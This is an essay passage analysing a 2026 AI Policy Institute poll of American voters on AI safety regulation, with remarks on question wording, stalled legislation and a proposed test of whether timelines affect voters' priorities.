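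Voters may not need a date or an incident to support regulation. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI but calls its research independent, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety standards addressing extreme risks, including AI that evades human control, over no regulation, which 8% chose. Respondents also preferred the standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. The questions, as the institute reports them, did not specify when dangerous AI might arrive.

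The institute's interest in the result is a reason for some caution, especially about its agree-or-disagree questions. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, but people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. The question that had voters choose between standards and no regulation is better evidence because it offered an alternative. Support for federal oversight still varied with the wording, from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

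A poll like this measures what people prefer when asked, not whether they would change their vote over it. American legislation has largely stalled despite these majorities, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

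Even if a near date doesn't win new supporters for regulation, it might still make existing supporters care more about the issue. Menon and Zhang's results give little reason to expect this, but they come from 2024 and concern jobs. The AI Policy Institute already shows different wordings of some questions to different voters, so it could test this by telling some voters that AI may escape human control by 2030 and others that it may do so by 2060, then asking both groups how much the issue would affect their vote.
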